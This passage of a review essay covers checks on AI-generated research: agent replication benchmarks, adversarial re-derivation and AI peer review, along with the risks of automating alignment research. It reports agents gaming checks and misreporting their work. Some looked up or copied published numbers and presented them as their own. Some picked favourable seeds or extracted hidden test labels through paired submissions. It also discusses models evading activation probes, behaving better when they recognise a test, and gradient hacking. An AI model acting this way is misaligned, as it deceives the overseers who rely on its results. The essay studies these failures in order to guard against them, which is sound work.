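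The study compares this 70% with the 100% that Claude Code achieved without the instruction, but in that earlier test the agent hadn't seen the paper either. With the paper and ordinary instructions it scored 63.3%, so the drop seems to have come from seeing the published results, and the extra instruction made no clear difference. The instruction did matter for Codex, which scored 90% with the paper alone and 60% with the instruction added. These percentages are rough because there were only ten impossible tasks.

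The test also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the code runs properly but gives a different number from the one in the paper. On the tasks that reproduce, the published number is the right answer, so an agent that steers its result towards that number gets a better score. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would report a discrepancy.

### Answers from memory, and how to hide them

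A model may also have seen the paper in training and memorised the result. Alizadeh and colleagues found little sign of this on their benchmark. Claude Code correctly identified the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers from the anonymised files. Its accuracy was also about the same for papers published before and after its training data ended. Neither test rules out that it had memorised some individual numbers.

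Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on the social science papers in CORE-Bench when the files included titles and authors' names. Without these, Claude Code solved 88.9% of the tasks and Codex 76.5%. The agents' memory of the papers could explain the drop, but not necessarily all of it, because Codex also gave no answer for 16.7% of the anonymised tasks.

An agent with internet access can look up a paper's results instead of repeating the experiment. Nadgir and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 found its input folder empty because of broken links. It didn't repair them, but searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number. The mistake was discovered because the number came from a different experiment in the same paper. If GPT-5.4 had copied the right number, someone checking only the answer would have seen what looked like a successful reproduction.

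To hide the original result from the replicating agent, someone else should remove the results from the paper, including the figures and the numbers in the abstract, and delete saved outputs and old logs from the code. The agent still needs the description of the method. When Codex had the whole paper, the share of tasks for which it produced no answer fell from 17.8% to 12.2%, so withholding everything would cause avoidable failures.

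Before the first run, the checker also has to set the metric, the number of seeds and how close the new result must be to count as a match. The agent then works without internet access and submits its result with the complete run log. A script compares the result with the published one only after the agent has submitted both.

The agents in both RECLAIM and *PAPERBENCHX* can see the published values, so neither is blind. Both rely on tracing or regenerating the evidence afterwards. That catches copied numbers, and Salunkhe and colleagues found nine runs in which the agent had passed off a number from the released files as its own. It is less effective against an agent that ran the experiment 20 times and submitted the result closest to the published value, unless the log includes the other 19 runs.

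A checker cannot hide a famous result from a model that has memorised it, but can change the experiment so that the memorised number is no longer correct. For example, a new random split of the data should give a slightly different score. If the model reports exactly the published score, the checker should look at how it got that number.

### What a failed repeat shows

An unsuccessful replication may mean that the original claim is wrong, or that the replicator made a mistake. Suppose 30% of the claims in some field are wrong, and an attempt to replicate a wrong claim appears to succeed 5% of the time. The table shows how likely a claim is to be wrong after one attempt:

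| Sound claims that the agent can replicate | Chance the claim is wrong after a failure | Chance the claim is wrong after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 4% |
| 95% | 89% | 2% |

A success is good evidence in both cases, provided the agent could not steer towards the answer. A failure is much weaker evidence when the agent often fails anyway, as the agents in RECLAIM did. In about three-quarters of the failures that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, the agent had not carried out a fair test, for example because it ran the wrong experiment or never got the software to work. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to rewrite the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

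In 76 other runs the agent did follow the method but got a number outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot say whether the cause was the agent, the random seeds or different hardware, because each agent attempted each paper only once and no human had reproduced the results on the same machines.

A large public effort in the summer of 2026 had the same difficulty. Over 19 days, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants fully reproduced 266 papers, and that 23% of the papers had at least one claim that someone contested or judged false. But for 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, and some of the supposed refutations were themselves wrong.

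A failed replication is more convincing if the replicator has first matched an undisputed number, such as the score of an older method in the same paper. This shows that the data, software and scoring are working. Using more seeds also makes the failure more convincing. With five runs per method and the standard deviation from the earlier example, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of up to about 1.9 points either way, so it doesn't refute a claim of a 1-point improvement.

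The evidence becomes much stronger once someone finds the cause. Abid mentions a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 ICML papers chosen for talks. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but in the released model the figure was 6.31%. Anyone can confirm a fault like that without repeating the experiment.

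### When repetition is too expensive to be a habit

Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a report in Chinese, gives SAI's estimates of what it costs to rerun everything in one of these papers. The median was about $8,900 at public cloud prices. The cost exceeded $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers that SAI got through, and the most expensive cost nearly $2.2 million. SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. That count includes experiments that SAI never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. When these are excluded, the median share of claims reproduced was still only 42% to 50%.

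Checking one well-chosen result is far cheaper. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues picked the cheapest experiment that would still support the central claim, and excluded papers that needed more than 96 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. An attempt cost $12.21 on average. The agents usually gave up early, but using all the computing time available to them would have cost only about $51 per attempt. Computing time made up 78% of the $12.21, so cheaper AI models would not reduce the cost much.

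Repeating runs with different seeds multiplies these costs. If one training run costs $100, the 72 runs in the earlier example cost $7,200, all to confirm a 1-point improvement. Nobody will do this for a large language model that takes weeks to train. Researchers can repeat the experiment with smaller models instead, but the result may not carry over. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for the summer effort, tells agents to label such reduced tests "toy" and not to present them as full reproductions. Short tests can also support a false claim. According to Abid, some counterexamples appeared only late in an experiment, and shorter runs had missed them.

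Four of the papers that SAI examined depend on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can run those experiments again, however much money they have.

When a rerun costs too much, an agent can still read the code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent do this for 100 randomly chosen papers. Of these, 87 had released code, but only eight had code the agent could find for every result it tried to trace. The agent reported 609 discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of them and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Reading the code can't confirm that it produces the published numbers, but it can reveal that a necessary script is missing, which would make a rerun pointless.

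Researchers also get little credit for repeating other people's work. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), now an official part of NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers this year. By comparison, RECLAIM drew its sample from 3,414 papers at the previous year's conference.

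## Having a second model try to refute the result

Replication tests a claim by repeating the work. Having a second model try to refute the claim often takes less effort. The model can look for a case where the claim fails or work out the answer independently. This method, called adversarial re-derivation, suits proofs and programs as well as experiments.

### The procedure, step by step

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to find a false claim that a 2023 machine-learning paper relied on. The claim was about matrices, which are tables of numbers. It said that the product of two covariance matrices, a common kind of positive semidefinite matrix, is always positive semidefinite. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is positive semidefinite if ax² + (b + c)xy + dy² is never negative, whatever the numbers x and y.

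The first step is to start the checker in a new session, without the notes or failed attempts of the model that wrote the result. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes and checks research proofs, and saw that a model tends to accept its own argument when checking it in the same session. Using the same model in a separate session worked better but still missed subtle flaws.

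The second model gets the exact claim without the argument for it, because a persuasive argument could lead it into the same mistake. It's also safer to ask it to "prove or disprove" the claim than to "prove" it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a test in which the best model wrote a confident "proof" of a false theorem about 29% of the time.

Next, the checker looks for a counterexample. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes this as guess and check: the model proposes a case, often an extreme one, and tests whether the claim fails there. For the matrix claim, it could try these two:

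A has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and gives (x + y)²

B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and gives x²

Neither number is ever negative. But the product AB has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and gives x² + xy. This is −1 when x = 1 and y = −2, so the claim is false.

If no counterexample turns up, the checker tries to derive the result itself. For an experiment, it might compute the reported accuracy from the raw outputs with its own code. Someone then compares the two versions, first checking that they answer the same question. An and colleagues found that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem or prove only a special case, so their system compares the statements word by word.

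If the two models disagree, something other than a model's opinion has to settle the matter, such as a short calculation, a program anyone can run, the text of a cited theorem or a Lean proof. Asking the models to debate doesn't settle it, because the more persuasive one may be wrong.

If the checker can't derive a hard theorem without seeing the argument, that is only weak evidence that the theorem is false. The checker should therefore read the argument in a second round, preferably in small pieces. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them when it read each paper in one go, and 71.6% when it read passage by passage with a running summary.

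### Why a counterexample is worth more than "unclear"

When a checker calls a step "unclear", the reader still has to do nearly all the work of finding out whether the step is wrong, the step is correct but badly explained, or the checker misunderstood it. A counterexample lets the reader confirm the error directly. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, says he can verify in a few minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. The counterexample that corrected Buzzard's exposition in July had the same advantage.

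Another case from Bianchi and colleagues shows the difference. A 2021 paper on neural networks for graphs (sets of nodes joined by links) claimed that its method always gives different graphs different outputs if each component of the method gives different inputs different outputs. The AI checker objected that the method pools the values from all the nodes, which discards the information about which value came from which node. This showed a gap in the proof, but perhaps someone could have filled it.

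A human reviewer then constructed two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes have the values 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other. The reviewer chose a network layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The method pools the values from before and after this layer:

First graph: 0 and 2 become 1 and 3, so the pool is {0, 1, 2, 3}

Second graph: 1 and 3 become 0 and 2, so the pool is {0, 1, 2, 3}

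The graphs differ but the outputs are the same, so no repair can save the theorem as stated.

A counterexample may refute only the careless wording of a claim. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on randomly chosen conjectures, and some of the counterexamples were so simple that the people who posed the conjectures had almost certainly meant to exclude them. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. The models often added that they had refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and listed changes that would rescue it. In such a case, whoever made the claim should correct the wording, and the checker should then try to refute the new version.

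### What AI reviewers have found

Most available evidence comes from AI reviewers that read the whole paper, including the argument. This setup is closer to the second round than to the first.

Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published machine-learning papers. A second GPT-5 call discarded objections it judged wrong. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and cost less than $0.50 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader.

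To estimate the detection rate, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If real mistakes are about as easy to find as planted ones, the 60 papers contain about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6 ≈ 6.5 mistakes each. This figure is rough, partly because those papers were not typical, as each had at least one flag that the system considered serious.

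Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to published theorems. Another was a faulty proof in a 2023 paper he co-wrote. A co-author had already noticed the error, and the theorem still seems to hold. Five out of five is encouraging, but if only 55% of such flags were right, he would still have had about a 5% chance of this result. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, and warns that when it finds none, that is far from a Lean certificate.

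*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system that gives several AI reviewers different jobs. One looks for gaps in the proof, another inspects the code, a third checks whether the result answers the original question, and a fourth tries extreme inputs. Nearly every result needed about ten rounds of criticism and revision. The system also found a three-item counterexample to a privacy proof in a 2020 paper that Kulkarni had co-written. Kulkarni reports that the reviewers caught many bugs but cannot guarantee correctness, and the study doesn't measure how many bugs they missed.

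The checker in QED has a better record. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances, but with a sample this small, up to about 16% of the proofs it accepts could still be wrong. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked these proofs, so a strict checklist and separate sessions can apparently work well even without a second model. An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

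Two more studies planted errors in papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, altered ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used 15 papers on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning.

| Study | Planted errors | Best single system | All systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, machine learning | 60% | Only one system |
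| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Litvak | 100, psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177, astrophysics | 70.6% | Not given |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180, machine learning | 81.1% | Not given |

How many errors a model finds depends heavily on its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked the agent Claude Code for a referee report without detailed instructions, it only read the paper and replied, and it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions and the same tools, it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers and found 61.0%.

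### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%. But some errors are hard for everyone, and models with similar training may share blind spots. If each checker misses a share *m* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

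The first term is the share that both would miss if they were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 35% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |

An independent second checker would catch 80% of the errors that the first one missed. If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch only 40%. In the earlier example, 30% of the results were wrong, and about 8% of those that passed one check were still wrong. A second check would reduce that to about 2% if it were independent, or about 5% with a correlation of 0.5.

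*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports such correlations for a simpler task, choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The formula gives a similar ratio, about 7.4, for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time.

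Other studies also found substantial correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. For estimating an average, *k* judges with correlation ρ carry as much information as this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are old, and forecasting is very different from checking proofs.

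The tests with planted errors are closer to the task. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues combined each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors when working alone. Together they missed 16.7% of the errors, but would have missed less than 1% if their misses had been independent.

Human work has the same problem. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote a program from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs mistakenly calculated the circle through three points when the specification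 required the smallest circle containing them, which is often smaller when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures by single programs. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that, but it doesn't help when two of the three programs have drawn the wrong circle.

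### Whether different models, prompts and tools restore independence

The physicist Steve Hsu recommends having one model generate an argument and others check it. In *How useful is AI for research?* (2026), he says that he often uses several model families because "different systems fail in different ways". The gains from pooling show that he is partly right, but the benefit depends on what one changes.

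Changing the prompt and rerunning the same model seem to help least. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main dataset, judges' errors were as strongly correlated when their prompts differed in style as when they shared one. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to choose a second model from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. In the newer study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so using models from different companies made no clear difference.

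Leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. Two leading judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong in about 4.8% of cases and disagree in about 6%. Extending the formula to unequal error rates shows that a leading judge and a small one are both wrong in about 3.6% of cases but disagree in about 35%. A person settling every disagreement would do more than five times the work for a modest reduction in shared errors.

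Tools help more reliably, because a calculation doesn't share a model's blind spots. In the astrophysics papers, letting Claude run code, with the same instructions, raised its detection rate by 16 percentage points for mathematical errors and 12 for numerical errors. The machine-learning papers had less to calculate, and the change there was too small to distinguish from chance.

The checker also has to use the tools. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, and it caught 26.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system by Zubeldia and colleagues that always retrieves the cited papers, caught 46.7%. Using a tool only when the models disagree is risky for the same reason. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that calls a logic solver when five models split three to two, so the solver never runs if all five make the same mistake.

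Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but a team can't safely multiply their miss rates to get the chance that both miss an error. It can estimate that chance by planting errors in the kind of work it does and counting how many both models miss.

### The cost of false alarms

A checker that rejects sound work wastes experts' time. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and tries to verify each step. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete. Some students used an unusual strategy that the system's library of lemmas didn't cover. Others left out details that a human reader would fill in, such as that the letters in P = UΣV stand for matrices.

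LeanSide reports when it couldn't verify a step, which is much like a verdict of "unclear". It doesn't look for counterexamples. It wrongly rejected only about 4% of correct steps, but if such errors were independent, a checker with this rate would reject 18% of sound five-step proofs and 87% of sound fifty-step proofs.

False alarms also make up a larger share of objections as the models producing the results improve. In the earlier example, a check with a 20% false-alarm rate rejected 240 wrong results and 140 sound ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 results were wrong, it would reject 80 wrong ones and 180 sound ones, so the reader would spend most of their time defending sound work.

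Objections to the mathematics seem the least reliable. Zubeldia and colleagues had AI judges and software assess what the reviewers flagged in unaltered papers. Among the leading systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Some false alarms have simple causes. In one case, software lost a square-root sign when converting a paper into text, and the checker used by Bianchi and colleagues then objected to the resulting formula.

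Measured false-alarm rates can be too high. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested checkers on papers whose authors had later corrected an error. If a checker found a different, unrecorded error in the same paper, the test counted it as a false alarm.

A model checking a proof can be both too lenient and too strict. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary prompts led models to accept invalid proofs and raise pedantic objections to valid ones. A stricter method that examined every step caught all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. One of its three false alarms came from an assumption that specialists take for granted and don't write down.

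Training a model only to find faults could make this worse. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on counterexamples to false theorems. The share of true theorems it recognised fell from 27% to zero. Further training, which rewarded the model only when a program confirmed the outcome, raised that share to 66%.

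Pooling several checkers combines their false positives as well as their discoveries. The systems in Litvak's comparison made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. That is about 364 per paper, which would take 30 hours to read at five minutes each. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were right. When Nguyen and colleagues opened their reviewer to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, but their main complaints were about false positives and nitpicks.

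The best protection is to have the checker report only objections it can support with a failing case, a calculation the reader can repeat, or two passages that contradict each other. A program can test many of these before a person sees them. The remaining objections can go into a separate list for the author to answer first.

This rule would filter out omissions, which are an important kind of error. The seven planted errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Nobody can give a counterexample to a missing sentence, so a checker needs a list of what each kind of paper must disclose.

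## Which failures matter most in alignment research

An error in a safety study of an AI model could lead a company to release a dangerous model, whereas the same kind of error in a paper on fluid flow misleads a few specialists until somebody finds it.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. A misaligned model might deceive its users, for example, or sabotage an attempt to shut it down. Scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden goal, is the hardest case to detect because the model has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching.

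AI agents already do much of this research. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Claude writes almost all of the research code on his team at Anthropic and reads most of the transcripts the team checks for bad behaviour. He expects AI systems to gradually become as good as people at alignment research.

### What researchers measure instead

People most want to know how a model will act when it could do serious harm, but nobody can safely put it in that position to find out. Researchers therefore use proxy measures. They test whether a model lies under pressure, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, and study "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a fault.

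Leike considers automated auditing the best proxy so far, though a very imperfect one. An AI agent puts the model in an invented situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI model then grades the transcript. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists shortcomings of current measurements. Models learn to evade the probes that monitor their internal activity, and testers use only a fraction of the computing power that a model would have in real use.

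A proxy can mislead even if the experiment is flawless. Suppose a model gives honest answers to 99% of factual questions when a user pushes it to lie. The code is correct, the test data is clean, and a replication gives the same figure. The model might still hide its own mistakes during a week of unsupervised work. These checks would not reveal that, because they only confirm that the experiment correctly measured honesty on factual questions.

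### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a result that experts can confirm, such as a proof or a working program. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, although people may still judge it well. For example, it is hard to define what a bus looks like, but anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. The difficulty comes with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, erring in the same direction each time, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

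Some alignment research tasks depend on judgement, such as deciding how much an honesty test shows about a model's honesty elsewhere, or combining many studies into a single estimate of risk. Work that looks clear-cut also involves small judgements of this kind. For example, an agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model did.

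Human researchers make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI-written alignment research will be harder to spot. First, optimisation pressure from training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Second, reviewers have more research to read, and in a large body of papers they can miss connections that would be obvious among ten. Third, AI-written papers have more in common than human ones, because the agents behind them share training data and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fourth, solutions for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow. Fifth, agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

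Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this last reason with a hypothetical agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the tested model can see the file name, the name reveals what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If the name gives the test away 90% of the time, the measured rate is:

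0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

Running the test ten thousand more times would make the 1.9% estimate more precise, but it would still be far below the true 10%. Renaming the file and rerunning the test would expose the problem. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle features of its style, and a reviewer wouldn't know which features to change.

The evidence for the five reasons is uneven. The experiment with human evaluators and RLHF supports the reason about optimisation pressure, and several studies have measured correlated errors between models. The file name is an invented example, and some unfamiliar mistakes might be easier to notice than familiar ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more errors after review than human work does. Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could.

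### Why there may be no second attempt

Scientists have misjudged important questions for decades and recovered. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether. This mistake did little harm before Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea.

Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the event that exposes a mistake could be the disaster they were trying to prevent. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Developers who want an AI system to make money can let it trade with a pretend portfolio, then with real money, and finally let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but the worst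 outcome is financial or legal. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a very powerful system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, and all the safe tests are indirect.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each model helps to assess its successor. This overall safety assessment is an estimate, based on all the available research, of how likely the next model is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys that model. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned model. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The real chance could be higher, because a misaligned model would then help to assess its successor.

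So far, researchers have been able to learn from their mistakes. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, and Anthropic corrected most of this before release. Leike, relying mainly on automated audits, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became more aligned during 2025. The claim that researchers lack safe feedback is therefore a prediction about models powerful enough to do irreversible damage. Leike accepts that current methods only work if people can read and understand what a model does. Griffin considers it an open question how far lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones, and how much of this argument holds depends on the answer.

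### Ten papers that share an assumption

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 20% risk that the next model is misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe:

1 : (4 × 2¹⁰) = 1 : 4,096, a risk of about 0.02%

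Now suppose that all ten papers rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and the papers then tell us nothing, the risk is:

0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 4%

This is more than 160 times the first figure, although no paper contains an error. More papers of the same kind would hardly help, since an eleventh would reduce the risk only from 4.02% to 4.01%. A study that lowered the chance of a false assumption from 20% to 5% would reduce the risk to about 1%. The risk would also be lower, at about 1.1%, if the papers had been chosen at the start so that five relied on one assumption and five on another, each with its own 20% chance of being false.

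The calculation contains a simplification. It leaves the chance that the assumption is false at 20%, even after ten favourable results, although the results are themselves evidence about the assumption. How much they tell us depends on what such studies report when the assumption is false. Suppose that when it is true, a study favours safety 80% of the time for a safe model and 40% of the time for a misaligned one. Bayes' rule then gives these values after ten favourable studies:

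| How often a study favours safety if the assumption is false | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.08% |
| 80% of the time | 5% |
| Always | 15% |

In the first row, ten consecutive favourable results would be very unlikely if the assumption were false, so they are good evidence that it is true. In the last row, the method cannot give an unfavourable result when its assumption is false, so ten favourable results barely reduce the original 20% probability that it is false. The agent's log-loss function, which returned 0 for any predictions, was such a method. Researchers can check for this fault by applying the method to a model organism they know to be misaligned.

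Real connections between papers are harder to map than one shared assumption, because agents share weights, reviewers share biases, and studies share methods. Papers can even be dependent as a group when every pair of them is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and someone records how each coin lands and whether they match. None of these three facts can be predicted from just one of the others, but any two determine the third.

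The connections can also change suddenly. Researchers have discussed whether a model could learn to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). If a new model could do this, the conclusions of every paper that had ruled it out would fail at the same time.

Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the connections easier to see, but if an agent selects the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which ones matter. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These help with known connections, but the dangerous connections are probably ones that nobody has noticed.

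### The case for automating the work anyway

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the main reason to accept some of these risks. AI systems may soon speed up the development of more powerful AI, and safety research will fall behind if it still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow. Slowing development would also help, but Carlsmith doubts the world will manage a long pause.

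He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they can check whether a number goes up. In normal empirical science they interpret experiments, which is less clear-cut but has worked well for centuries. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

Carlsmith places most current alignment research in the second group and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Deciding whether a model is safe belongs partly in the third group, because someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk. He therefore suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to improve how people judge the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

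He also points out that a reader can evaluate the process behind a piece of research as well as the research itself. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's motives only has to catch honest mistakes, but may not know enough about an AI system to trust it that way. Studying how models behave across many tasks, and what happens inside them, could help reviewers judge whether to trust them.

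Bowkis and colleagues agree that two approaches are worth pursuing, but they see an unsolved problem in each. Developers can train agents on tasks that people judge well and hope that the skill carries over to tasks people can't evaluate, though nobody can confirm that it has. Developers can also break a difficult judgement into easier parts, but existing methods don't explain how to put the parts back together when their errors are correlated, as in the ten papers.

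### An early test with a clear score

Two experiments from 2026 show what agents can do when success has a number. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They had to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap that they recover:

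(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels, a trained model that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they had more working hours and could invent new methods, but the difference in scores is very large.

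The best method also worked on other kinds of data, with scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly, having tried only one way of getting the model's preferences.

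The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest.

An agent extracted hidden test labels by submitting its predictions twice, changing only its answer to one question, and checking which submission scored higher. It did this for the five questions it was least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours.

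Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these shortcuts, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on. Testing on different questions didn't always help, because the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked there too. They recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. They also found the agents' ideas understandable and quicker to check than to invent, so arguments that humans cannot follow were not yet a problem here.

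### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

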